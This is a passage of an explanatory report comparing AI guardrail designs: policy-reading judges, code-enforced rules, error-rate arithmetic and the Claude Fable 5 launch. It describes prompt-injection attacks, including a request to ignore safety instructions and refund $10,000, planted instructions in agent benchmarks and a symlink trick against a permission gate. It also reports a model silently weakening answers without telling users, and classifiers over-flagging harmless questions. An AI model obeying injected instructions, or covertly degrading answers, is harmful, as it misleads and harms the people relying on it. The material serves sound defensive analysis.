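OpenAI admits two main limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate, so OpenAI suggests training one for more complex risks. This fits Anthropic's finding that its small trained classifiers beat a larger prompted model on chemical weapons. The safeguard models also take too much time and computing to run on everything, yet OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for people who need "real-time context and automation at scale".

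In its own systems, OpenAI limits the computing required by using Safety Reasoner as the second tier of a cascade, as in its biology monitor. In other cases, Safety Reasoner runs in the background while the user is already reading the answer, and OpenAI can step in afterwards. Even so, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of computing in some recent launches, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's much narrower CBRN system.

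OpenAI also warns that the written reasoning can misstate the policy, so a sensible explanation does not prove that the judge decided for that reason. Users can also persuade the models to ignore their instructions. In one test, the user tried to make the model say "access granted" against the instructions in its system message. The smaller safeguard model resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the original gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI ran this test with the models acting as chatbots, a use it advises against, but a judge also reads text by people who would like to control its answer.

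### Writing out the reasoning only for hard clauses

Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues at the bank Capital One found that this kind of judging can be slow (*ADAGUARD*, 2026). The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard took an average of 8 seconds per item at low effort and 63 seconds at high effort, yet it scored lower at high effort on every dataset they used.

Most inputs are easy to judge, so the researchers built AdaGuard to reason only when it expects a hard decision. It receives an input x and a list of K policies, P = (p₁, …, p_K), and returns VIOLATION or COMPLIANCE for each policy. It can also write a reasoning trace r_k for policy k before giving that verdict. The reasoning budget is the number of policies for which it does so:

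B(x, P, m) = Σ_k 1[r_k ≠ null], summed over k = 1, …, K

The term in brackets is 1 if there is a reasoning trace and 0 otherwise. The operator sets the mode m. B is 0 with reasoning off and K with reasoning on. In automatic mode, AdaGuard predicts whether each policy is easy or hard to apply to the input and reasons only about the hard ones.

Clauses 1 and 3 of the refund policy need only a comparison of numbers, while clause 2 depends on what the customer said about the sale. If AdaGuard rates only clause 2 as hard, the budget is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 instead of 3. It should then return only COMPLIANCE for clauses 1 and 3, but a short explanation and VIOLATION for clause 2. Kazemi Rad and colleagues define the task as checking what users write, so the shop would have to test separately whether AdaGuard works on a chatbot's replies.

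AdaGuard learns what counts as hard from three other models. If their verdicts on a training example tend to disagree, the example gets a "hard" label. The researchers then train AdaGuard by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a score for each. Whenever it chooses to reason, they also generate a verdict without reasoning, and they compare the two:

| With reasoning | Without reasoning | Reward |
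|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1.5 |
| Right | Right, hard case | +1.0 |
| Right | Right, easy case | +0.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

The reward for reasoning is highest when it corrects a mistake and lowest when it turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. A separate reward penalizes AdaGuard for skipping reasoning on a case that the other models found hard.

The researchers tested the judges on policies from 20 categories that they had kept out of AdaGuard's training data. Language models wrote the policies and the reference verdicts, and people then checked the quality of both.

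| Judge | F1 on new policies | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 73.7% | 0.8 s |
| WildGuard | 77.5% | 1.4 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7% | 8.1 s |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 77.7% | 63.0 s |
| Gemma 4 26B, prompted | 88.8% | 3.9 s |
| AdaGuard, reasoning off | 86.6% | 2.6 s |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on | 88.2% | 11.6 s |
| AdaGuard, automatic | 88.2% | 7.5 s |

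The best evidence for judges that read the policy is the gap between AdaGuard and the two guard models at the top, which learned a fixed set of harm categories. Even without reasoning, AdaGuard beat WildGuard by 9 points. gpt-oss-safeguard did equally well at low reasoning effort, on policies OpenAI had not written.

The case for having the judge write out its reasoning is weaker. Written reasoning raised AdaGuard's score by 1.6 points, and the automatic mode kept that gain while taking about a third less time. But Gemma 4 26B, a general-purpose Google model with no special training as a judge, was slightly more accurate than AdaGuard's automatic mode and took about half as long. AdaGuard's advantage is that it uses a much smaller Gemma model and so needs less hardware. An organization that can already run the larger model may do just as well with a good prompt.

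### Keeping the reasoning inside the model

Written reasoning is slow because a language model produces it one token at a time. At each step the model turns its internal state into a token, then reads that token back before producing the next. LPG, short for Latent Policy Guardrail, leaves out the words. It converts the internal state h_t directly into the next input:

e_(t+1) = Proj(h_t)

Proj is a conversion that the model learns in training. Li and colleagues call each such step a latent token. About ten of these tokens replace the paragraphs a reasoning model would write.

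LPG divides the judge's work into three stages. It first infers what the user really wants, in case a role-play or a hypothetical question conceals a harmful request, and then considers which clauses apply. Both of these stages use latent tokens. Only the third stage, the verdict, produces text, in a fixed form such as "safe" or "unsafe, policy 2". The correct verdict for the lamp is "unsafe, policy 2", and the shop's software can read the clause number directly.

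Nobody can label a latent token as right or wrong, so LPG learns from a teacher model that writes out its reasoning in full. In training, LPG must match the teacher's internal state at the point where the verdict begins. Without this requirement, its accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points. Its latent tokens must also hold enough information to reproduce a short summary of what the teacher wrote at each stage. Li and colleagues had found that existing judges often attended too little to the clauses they were given, so they gave every training example a different list of policies to keep LPG from memorizing the rules or their order.

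The 4-billion-parameter version of LPG averaged 84.5% accuracy and an F1 of 77.9% on tests with supplied policies. It ran about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model of similar size that reasons in words. Li and colleagues found that LPG with ten latent tokens came close to the accuracy of full written reasoning in about a fifth of the time. They timed the models on one item at a time, so the speed differences might change on a server that handles many requests together.

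In exchange for this speed, the operator gets a policy citation without an explanation. If LPG wrongly cited clause 2 for a lamp sold at full price, the shop could not tell whether the error came from LPG's interpretation of the clause or of the purchase.

### Picking the policy before judging

gpt-oss-safeguard, AdaGuard and LPG all read every policy they receive, which becomes expensive when a company has hundreds of pages of rules. Jev-Guard finds the relevant policy first. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Guard*, based the design on Jev, a "decision model" that the company TypeSafe AI opened to early users in September 2026. As TechTrenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* explains, Jev writes no text. It answers set questions with a choice, a score or a yes/no probability. Jev-Guard does the same with a small open model, Qwen3.5-2B.

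Its policies form a tree with 73 end points, or leaves, covering harmful content, cybersecurity, privacy, and compliance with particular laws or company terms. At each branch, the model scores the description of each option and follows the one with the highest score. At the leaf, it reads the policy there and returns "safe" or "unsafe", along with a category from the leaf's list. Operators can edit the tree without retraining the model.

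The shop would add a leaf for refunds. Its software would have to request a compliance check from Jev-Guard and name the refund policy, because the router relies on the caller for both. Jev-Guard should then follow the branches to the refund leaf and return "unsafe", perhaps with the category "clearance item refunded in cash" if the shop had listed one. It would give no reasons. The shop would also need to test the new leaf, since Hu and colleagues found that the model did not always follow edits to the tree.

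On 7,033 test cases, Jev-Guard was right 93.7% of the time. A version of the same small model that generates its answer as text scored 93.4%, a difference too small to show which is more accurate. Jev-Guard's median time was 58 milliseconds, compared with 514 for the text-generating version, not counting the search through the tree. A complete review averaged 240 milliseconds, including 88 for finding the leaf, 71 for judging the action under its policy, and most of the rest for a separate decision on whether to permit the action.

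Finding the policy first may reduce accuracy. On 128 cases, Hu and colleagues compared the tree with a single prompt that held all 73 leaves. The tree was faster, taking 205 milliseconds to the long prompt's 725, but on the 86 cases with a safety label it was right 66% of the time, compared with 79% for the long prompt. Giving the judge the correct leaf raised the tree's score only to 67%, so bad routing cannot explain the gap. The gap might be due to chance, because the sample is small. The long prompt also made a serious error in 115 of the 128 cases, returning categories from outside the correct leaf's list.

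Jev-Guard's most striking speed figures come from a test on agents and do not measure policy reading. Hu and colleagues ran an agent in the Hermes harness on simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Jev-Guard's review took an average of 1.33 seconds per normal task, compared with 4.80 seconds for a language model acting as judge. Both figures are for the separate permission decision, which uses a general default policy and not the policy at the leaf. Editing the refund leaf would therefore change Jev-Guard's diagnosis without changing what the agent could do.

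The slower judge was deepseek-flash, a general-purpose model accessed through a remote service, so network delays may account for part of the difference in speed. The paper's abstract describes it as a fine-tuned model, but the account of the experiment does not. In 64 normal tasks, Jev-Guard stopped 25 proposed actions and deepseek-flash stopped three. Agents checked by Jev-Guard finished 51 of the tasks, and those checked by deepseek-flash finished 57. Neither judge let a detected violation through, but the agent committed none without a guard either, so the test cannot show that Jev-Guard made anything safer.

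### Tests of decision models by companies that sell checks

On 2 October 2026 the software company Red Hat published *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), which compares Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. The benchmark is meant for companies deciding which kind of check to install. Red Hat sells guardrails as part of its AI platform, so it was testing a rival to its own product, and an independent comparison would carry more weight. One of the benchmark's three authors also writes Red Hat's guides for guardrail customers, including *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (Geada, 2026).

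*Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* describes a test by Abnormal AI, which sells e-mail security and so has a commercial interest of its own. The test is still useful because it covered 40 models. Each model received 1,985 synthetic e-mails and the same plain-language questions, such as whether the message was an attack. Large general-purpose models scored highest overall, while Jev and a similar service from OpenAI scored well for their price. Because a false alarm removes a genuine e-mail from someone's inbox, Abnormal AI also measured how many attacks each model could catch at 99% precision, meaning that 99% of the e-mails it flagged were attacks. Most models caught only a small fraction at that level. OpenAI's service did much better, so a fast decision model can catch attacks with few false alarms, but most of those available cannot yet do so.

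TypeSafe itself has published a list of Jev's weaknesses. TechTrenches reports that Jev does not count reliably, loses accuracy when an answer requires several steps, and gets worse as irrelevant material builds up in its input. These faults are a problem for a judge of refund policies, which has to count the days since delivery and apply clause 2 only as an exception to clause 1.

Asking smaller questions partly solves this problem. In a test described by TechTrenches, an engineer used Jev to check 130 computer commands. Splitting one vague judgement into separate questions and combining the answers in ordinary code cut false positives from 14.5% to 1.8%. For the lamp, the shop could ask the judge only whether the reply promises money back. The shop's order records show the delivery date, the price and whether the lamp was on clearance, and a few lines of code can apply the three clauses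 to them.

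## The case for fixed rules enforced outside any model

Supporters of fixed rules argue that ordinary software should enforce any rule a company can state exactly, and that AI judges should handle only the rest. A language model decides by reading text, so a cleverly written plea for an exception can lead it to approve a refund it should refuse. The plea has no effect on code that only compares the refund amount with a £200 limit.

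Fixed rules written in code cost almost nothing to run and keep working when a company replaces its model. Google recommends a "zero-trust" design to people who build agents with its tools, meaning they should assume that someone will trick the model and put the firm guarantees outside it. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* gives the example of a request to ignore the safety instructions and issue a $10,000 refund, which a rule can stop before any money moves. Google also advises running automated tests to confirm that the rules still work after the prompt or model changes.

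Few people want to rely on fixed rules alone. Díaz and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, favour combining fixed controls with defences based on a model's reasoning. People disagree mostly about how much of a policy can be written as exact rules.

### How software enforces a rule

A rule does not work if the agent can bypass it, for instance by opening its own network connection instead of going through the gateway. Google's design prevents this by running any code the agent writes in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no outgoing network connection.

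An allowlist names the tools an agent may use and the places it may send things, and the software refuses everything else. Whoever writes the list doesn't have to foresee every bad destination, but the software must check where an action actually leads. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a test in which the model has permission to delete files in one folder. The system issues a digital permit before the model runs and never shows it to the model. A gate then compares the permit with the file path in the model's proposed call. Some test cases used a link inside the permitted folder that led outside it, which would fool a gate that compared only names.

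An output schema is a fixed format that the model's answer must fit. If the format has room only for an order number and an amount, a refund assistant can't insult a customer in it, though it can still enter the wrong amount.

A hard-rule override lets code overrule an AI judge. In *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a guide from the software company Temporal, a language model labels users' posts "safe", "review" or "block". Code then checks for banned words, phone numbers and e-mail addresses, and any match changes the label to "block". In the guide's example, the model passes a friendly product review that contains an e-mail address. The code blocks the review and records the reason for the block alongside the model's reasoning.

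The code can only make a verdict stricter, so it can catch violations that the model missed but can't unblock a harmless post that the model wrongly blocked. Any mistakes it adds are false positives.

### A payment limit beside a ban on misleading advice

Suppose a bank's assistant pays bills and answers questions about savings under two rules:

1. The assistant can pay out no more than £500 a day from a customer's account.
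2. The assistant must not give misleading advice.

The first rule fits on one line:

paid today + new payment ≤ £500

Before sending any money, the payment software checks that the payment won't take the assistant's total over the limit. It gets the amount already paid from the bank's records and the amount of the new payment from the payment instruction, and ignores anything the assistant wrote about either. If the assistant has already paid out £320, the software allows a payment of £150, which brings the total to £470. It then refuses another £40, because that would bring the total to £510, which is over the limit.

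Even this rule has to be implemented carefully. It has to limit the total, because with only a limit on each payment, the assistant could send £499 again and again. If two payments of £150 arrive at the same moment and the software adds each one separately to the earlier £320, both pass and the total reaches £620. The software therefore has to check the limit and reserve the money in a single step. It should also refuse the payment if the check crashes.

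Suppose a customer says she will need her savings in five months, and the assistant replies that a certain share fund is a good place for her money because it has risen every year for five years. The claim about the past may be true, but the reply is misleading because the fund could fall just before she needs to sell. A ban on the phrase "guaranteed return" would miss this reply, and it would also block the useful warning that no share fund offers a guaranteed return. Catching the misleading reply requires reading it together with her question, and doing that in real time requires an AI judge.

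### Exact rules can be wrong

Two experiments show how much fixed rules can achieve and how easily they go wrong. Both used τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for businesses such as an airline and a shop. The airline's tools carry out a well-formed request even if the airline's policy forbids it.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes four hand-written checks for the airline. Each check reads the proposed tool call and the booking database, and blocks the call if it breaks that check's rule. GPT-4o mini completed 29.6% of the tasks without the checks and 42.0% with them, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. Success rose because a forbidden cancellation leaves the booking in the wrong state, while blocking it lets the agent try something else.

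The checks varied widely in quality. In an audit, the cancellation check stopped 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage check stopped 42, only two of them correctly.

Writing checks by hand takes a programmer's time for every rule. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) instead had a language model translate the written policy into rules, which ordinary software then enforced without calling a model. Many of the translations were defective. For example, a shop's policy told agents to identify the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools for identifying customers, so no conversation could have got past that step.

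An automatic check repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop because of structural faults like this one. It could not detect a rule that was structurally sound but meant the wrong thing. In a trial with a telephone company's policy, an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. The researchers found the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations where the agent had succeeded.

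The rules that survived worked well. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. The share of the agent's database changes that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes, so part of its improvement came from doing less. But it completed 47.6% of tasks without breaking a rule, up from 32.4%, so the rules did more than stop it from acting.

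About half of the shop's remaining violations fell under two clauses that the translation had left out, and an operator gets no warning when a rule is missing. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that a deterministic rule can still be wrong, and recommends tests that include independently written scenarios. Yu and colleagues have published their rules but not their software, so outsiders cannot rerun the whole system.

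### Checking an answer against encoded rules

Amazon Web Services (AWS) applies exact rules to text as well as actions. The Automated Reasoning checks in its Bedrock Guardrails service compare a chatbot's answer with rules extracted from a company's documents. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow those rules.

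AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that the process has two steps. Language models first translate the question and answer into values for a list of variables. A solver, which is a program that tests whether logical statements are consistent, then compares those values with the rules. One of AWS's example rules is:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

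Under the rule, a full-time employee with more than 12 months' service is eligible for parental leave. Suppose an employee tells the chatbot that she works full time and has been there for 18 months, and it replies that she is eligible. The models should translate this as isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18 and eligibleForParentalLeave = true. The solver then returns VALID and identifies the rule that proves the answer.

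Writing such rules is harder than it looks. If she had only six months' service, the chatbot's "yes" would come back as SATISFIABLE, meaning that it could be true or false, rather than INVALID, because the rule establishes who is eligible but not who is ineligible. To catch the wrong answer, the company has to add a rule that excludes everyone else.

The bank could use the same method to make part of its ban on misleading advice exact. It might decide that a share fund is unsuitable for money a customer needs within five years:

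`(=> (< monthsUntilNeeded 60) (not fundSuitable))`

For the reply about the fund, the translation should set monthsUntilNeeded to 5 and fundSuitable to true, and the solver would then return INVALID. But this works only if a language model translates "a good place for her money" as a claim that the fund is suitable. AWS acknowledges that the translation may contain errors, and promises a sound result only when it is correct. Several models translate the text separately, and the share that agree becomes a confidence score. If they all make the same mistake, the score will still be high.

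AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists other limits. A VALID result covers only what the variables capture. A student's claim that a fake doctor's note allows late homework might pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The checks don't protect against prompt injection (hidden instructions). They also report findings without blocking anything, so the company's application has to act on them. The mathematical guarantee covers only the logic, because the checks still rely on AI to interpret the text.

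### What the decidability theorem rules out

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* gives a short proof of a limit on perfect guards. In the proof, a policy is a set B of forbidden texts. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output and always finishes with a verdict, "block" or "pass". It is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The theorem also assumes that the model could produce any finite text, given the right prompt and random choices.

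Under these assumptions, an exact guard exists if and only if B is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every text whether it belongs to B. One half of the proof is immediate, because such an algorithm can serve as the guard.

For the other half, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a text w is forbidden. They run the model on each combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until some prompt u produces w. The search must end because every text is a possible output. They then give u and w to the guard, whose verdict must be right because w is an output of the model for u. This procedure decides B, so an undecidable policy can't have an exact guard.

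Any guard for an undecidable policy must make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and get an algorithm that decides the policy, but no such algorithm exists.

A ban on programs that would ever delete a user's files is undecidable. For any program M, we can write a second program that runs M harmlessly and deletes the files if M finishes. To enforce the ban exactly, a guard would have to block the second program if M finishes and allow it otherwise, but Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

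The theorem has limited practical force because real models stop at a maximum length. They can produce only finitely many texts, and any finite set is decidable, since a guard could look each text up in a table. Nobody could build that table by listing every text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* also proves that, for an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every maximum length. But a perfect guard for a particular model might still exist, and the theorem does not show that it would need a lot of computation.

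A guard that makes infinitely many mistakes can still have a tiny error rate, because all of them could be on texts that almost never occur. The theorem also does not settle whether a ban on misleading advice is enforceable, because "misleading" does not define a set of texts until someone specifies exactly what it covers. The theorem disproves any claim that a product can perfectly enforce every possible policy, but it gives a bank little help in choosing between a rule and a judge.

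A companion result supports the case for fixed rules more directly. A monitor, which tracks a program's actions as the program runs, can perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions if it detects every action and can stop each one in time. No guard can always predict from a program's text whether it will delete the files, but a monitor can block the deletion when the program attempts it. The bank's payment limit works the same way. But if the forbidden action is delivering a certain kind of text, the monitor has to judge the text and faces the same limit as a guard.

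### Rules that cannot read meaning

The main objection to fixed rules is that they cannot take account of what a text means, which is usually what makes it harmful. This is a problem even for rules that govern actions. Yu and colleagues also tested their rules on AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. In the banking tasks, one rule allowed payments only to people the customer had named or who already appeared in the account's history. With the rules in force, the attackers' success rate fell from 46.5% to zero, while success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. The payment rule could not distinguish a real bill from a planted instruction, so it also blocked an honest request to pay a bill whose account number appeared only on the bill.

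Similar rules did much more damage in the office messaging tasks. They stopped every attack but cut success on ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. Agents there often have to open a link or write to a channel that they found in someone's message, and the attacks ask for the same kinds of action. (Yu and colleagues wrote the policies for these tasks themselves, so a more skilful author might lose less.)

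Supporters reply that a rule can limit the damage from an attack without detecting it. In 8 of the 288 banking attacks, the agent responded to the planted instruction by paying someone already in the account's history, so the customer lost money but the attacker didn't get it.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* gives a formula that helps to show what a spending limit adds. Let α be the share of uses that come from attackers, σ the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the least that such an output costs. Then:

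expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Suppose that one use in 1,000 is an attack, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the bank £20,000. The expected loss is 0.001 × 0.05 × £20,000, or £1 per use. A spending limit that holds each loss to £500 reduces this to 2.5p, even if the judge catches no more attacks. Without the limit, the judge would have to cut the share of attacks that succeed from 5% to 0.125% to achieve the same reduction. The bank would also need a limit across all its customers, because an attacker whose trick works on 10,000 accounts could still take £5 million in a day.

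This reply works only for harm that the assistant does through its own actions. A customer who believes the advice about the fund can still move £50,000 with her own banking app, where the assistant's £500 limit does not apply.

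## How many errors are tolerable

When exact rules can't settle a case, as with the bank's advice on savings, an AI judge has to decide, and it will sometimes be wrong. Even a false-positive rate of 0.05% may be too high, depending on how rare real violations are and what happens to the people the check flags by mistake.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a company checks 10 million exchanges, and in 100 of them the user is really getting help with a weapon. The check has a false-positive rate of 0.05% and a false-negative rate of 10%. It catches 90 of the 100 violations. It also flags 0.05% of the other 9,999,900 exchanges, which is about 5,000. Its precision is therefore

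90 / (90 + 5,000) ≈ 1.8%

If a check screens 10 million exchanges, catches 90 of the 100 violations among them, and wrongly flags 0.05% of the acceptable exchanges, only about one flag in 57 is right. The number of violations is hypothetical, but the error rate is realistic, since Anthropic's final classifier system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. Its first system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. With a false-positive rate of 0.38%, the check would flag about 38,000 acceptable exchanges to catch the same 90 violations, and one flag in 423 would be right.

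In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The base rate matters as much as the quality of the check:

| Violations in 10 million | False-positive rate | False flags | Violations caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.38% | 38,000 | 90 | 0.24% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 4,995 | 9,000 | 64% |
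| 10,000 | 0.38% | 37,962 | 9,000 | 19% |

Catching more violations hardly improves precision. A check that caught all 100 violations would still have a precision of only 2%. For half the flags to be right, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.0009%, or 90 false alarms in 10 million exchanges.

Low precision can be acceptable, depending on what happens after a wrong flag. If flagged users get an answer from a weaker model, about one exchange in 2,000 gets a somewhat worse answer unnecessarily, which most companies could tolerate. If an employee spends five minutes reviewing each flag, the company pays for about 424 hours of work to find 90 violations, or 3,174 hours at the higher error rate. If the company automatically closes every flagged account, it could remove 5,000 innocent customers.

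### Setting the threshold by cost

A rule for setting the threshold can take these consequences into account. Let p be the probability that an exchange violates the policy, C_FP the loss from flagging an acceptable exchange, and C_FN the loss from missing a violation. Assume that correct decisions cause no loss.

Flagging is a mistake only if the exchange is acceptable, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Passing the exchange is a mistake only if it is a violation, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

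(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN)

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a wrong flag costs £1 in lost time and annoyance. Missing a weapons exchange costs £10,000 on average, since most come to nothing but a very few end in disaster. The probability threshold for flagging one is then 1 / 10,001, or about 0.01%. If missing a rude reply costs 25p, the threshold is 1 / 1.25, or 80%. The company should therefore block a possible weapons answer on a faint suspicion, but block a possible insult only when it is fairly sure.

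With these costs, the 5,000 false flags in the weapons example cost £5,000 and the 90 correct flags save £900,000. A rudeness check with the same error rates and the same number of violations would also cost £5,000 but save only £22.50.

The rule applies to each exchange separately, so a check that is worth having overall can still have the wrong threshold. If lowering the threshold caught one more weapons exchange but wrongly flagged 20,000 more harmless ones, the change would lose £10,000, even though the check as a whole would still save far more than it cost.

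The rule works only if p is a true probability, and many judges' scores are not. The larger problem is that nobody knows C_FN for a weapon. If C_FN is raised from £10,000 to £1 million, the threshold falls to about 0.0001%, which is below the base rate of 0.001%. The company should then block any exchange it knows nothing about and let through only those that look clearly safe. People who agree on every error rate can therefore still disagree about whether to block almost everything, because they estimate C_FN differently.

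Falling back to a weaker model lowers C_FP, because a wrongly flagged user loses less from a weaker answer than from a refusal. The developer can therefore justify flagging more. But the weaker model may still give an attacker some help, in which case a correct flag prevents only the difference in harm between the two models.

### What a second check does to the errors

A cascade can cut false positives sharply. Suppose the second check reads only what the first one flags, and the system blocks an exchange only if both flag it. Let f₁ and f₂ be their false-positive rates and m₁ and m₂ their false-negative rates. If their errors are independent:

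combined false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

combined false-negative rate = 1 − (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂)

If the first check wrongly flags 5% of acceptable exchanges and misses 5% of violations, and the second wrongly flags 1% and misses 10%, then together they wrongly flag 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05% and miss 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%. The second check removes 99 in 100 false alarms, but the pair misses more violations than either check alone.

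Independence is a strong assumption. If both checks react to the word "toxin", the second will often repeat the first one's mistakes. The general formulas replace f₂ and m₂ with the second check's error rates on the exchanges that the first has flagged. At the extreme, every acceptable exchange that the second check would flag is one that the first has flagged too, and every violation that the first check misses is one that the second would also have missed:

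| | Independent errors | Errors that overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable exchanges flagged | 0.05% | 1% |
| Violations missed | 14.5% | 10% |
| False flags in 10 million exchanges | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Violations caught out of 100 | 85 or 86 | 90 |

Overlap between the two checks' errors makes false alarms 20 times as common and misses slightly less common. A developer who multiplies two small error rates without testing the checks on the same traffic may promise far fewer false alarms than users will see.

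When a system blocks any exchange that either of two checks flags, a violation gets through only if both checks miss it, so overlapping errors raise the miss rate. Checks that individually miss 5% and 10% of violations would together miss only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% if their errors were independent, but 5% if they overlapped completely. Attackers can deliberately create this overlap by searching for a disguise that fools both checks. It therefore mattered that Anthropic's activation probe and text classifier tended to make different errors.

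### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced these trade-offs in public when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to a small group of partners because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic released Fable to everyone else and runs classifiers on every user request. When the classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competitor), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice.

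Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the two models, explains that the Messages API, through which other companies' software calls Claude, blocked a flagged request by default and returned a reason. Developers had to opt in to fallback or write their own. A wrong flag could therefore stop a developer's program halfway through a job, whereas a chat user got a somewhat worse answer.

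Anthropic expected its classifiers to flag many harmless requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described this method as a "safety margin". Anthropic sets the classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, to make it harder for a dangerous request to get through. The margin for Fable was much larger than in any earlier launch.

Anthropic announced that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure is hard to compare with the 0.05% from its earlier tests, because a session can contain many exchanges. If every session had 20 exchanges and flags occurred at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges. But flags do not occur at random, and an average over all users gives little indication of how often a biologist would trigger them.

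The figure also doesn't show how many flags were right. Suppose the classifiers flagged 4% of sessions and one session in 1,000 was malicious. Even if they caught every malicious session, 39 of every 40 flags would have been wrong.

Users soon gave examples. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after the launch and got a downgrade, he writes in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. By the time he published, the question got a normal answer. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that standard cancer terminology had set off the safeguards, according to the Italian technology site ilSoftware.it. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

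Anthropic had chosen to send most biology requests to Opus 4.8, so flagging the protein question was correct under its own policy, although both Anthropic and its users call such cases false positives. A developer can make a classifier look more accurate by broadening the policy, even though the classifier still blocks the same homework questions.

### The hidden safeguard

A fourth restriction caused more anger than all the downgrades. Anthropic worried that Fable would help other companies build powerful models without adequate safeguards, so it added a check for requests about advanced AI development, such as setting up the infrastructure to train a large language model. When the check flagged a request, Fable gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user or switching them to another model.

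The original system card, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes, listed ways to apply this safeguard, including altering the prompt and using steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* pointed out that Anthropic's launch post had left the safeguard out.

Anthropic estimated that its covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic. On 10 million exchanges that would be 3,000, fewer than the false alarms in the weapons example, but the reaction was fierce. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the responses. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser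 on AI, thought the limits strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected that a researcher using AI to fight Alzheimer's disease would find the model getting worse at the AI part of the job.

The harm done by each error helps to explain why so small a rate caused so much trouble. Someone who sees a refusal can go elsewhere, but someone who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it for days, or publish a test of the model that measures the safeguard instead. The secrecy also did harm beyond the 0.03%, because any AI researcher who got a poor answer now had reason to wonder whether Anthropic had caused it.

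Late on 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic backed down. Flagged requests about AI development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API developers would receive a reason. The company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and revised the system card on 11 June.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for originally hiding the safeguard, which is about error rates. When a safeguard is visible, an attacker who sees a notice knows the attempt failed and can reword it until the notice disappears. The developer therefore has to build a sturdier check, which takes time. A hidden safeguard doesn't give attackers this feedback, so Anthropic could aim it narrowly and launch quickly with "very few false positives". A spokesperson told Goldman that users might now see more false positives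 while the company refined the classifiers.

The argument is sound, but secrecy also prevents complaints from the people affected, which are the best evidence about false positives. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked whether there were very few false positives. Users who get a notice for an innocent question can report it, and many did within days of the launch.

### What later versions changed

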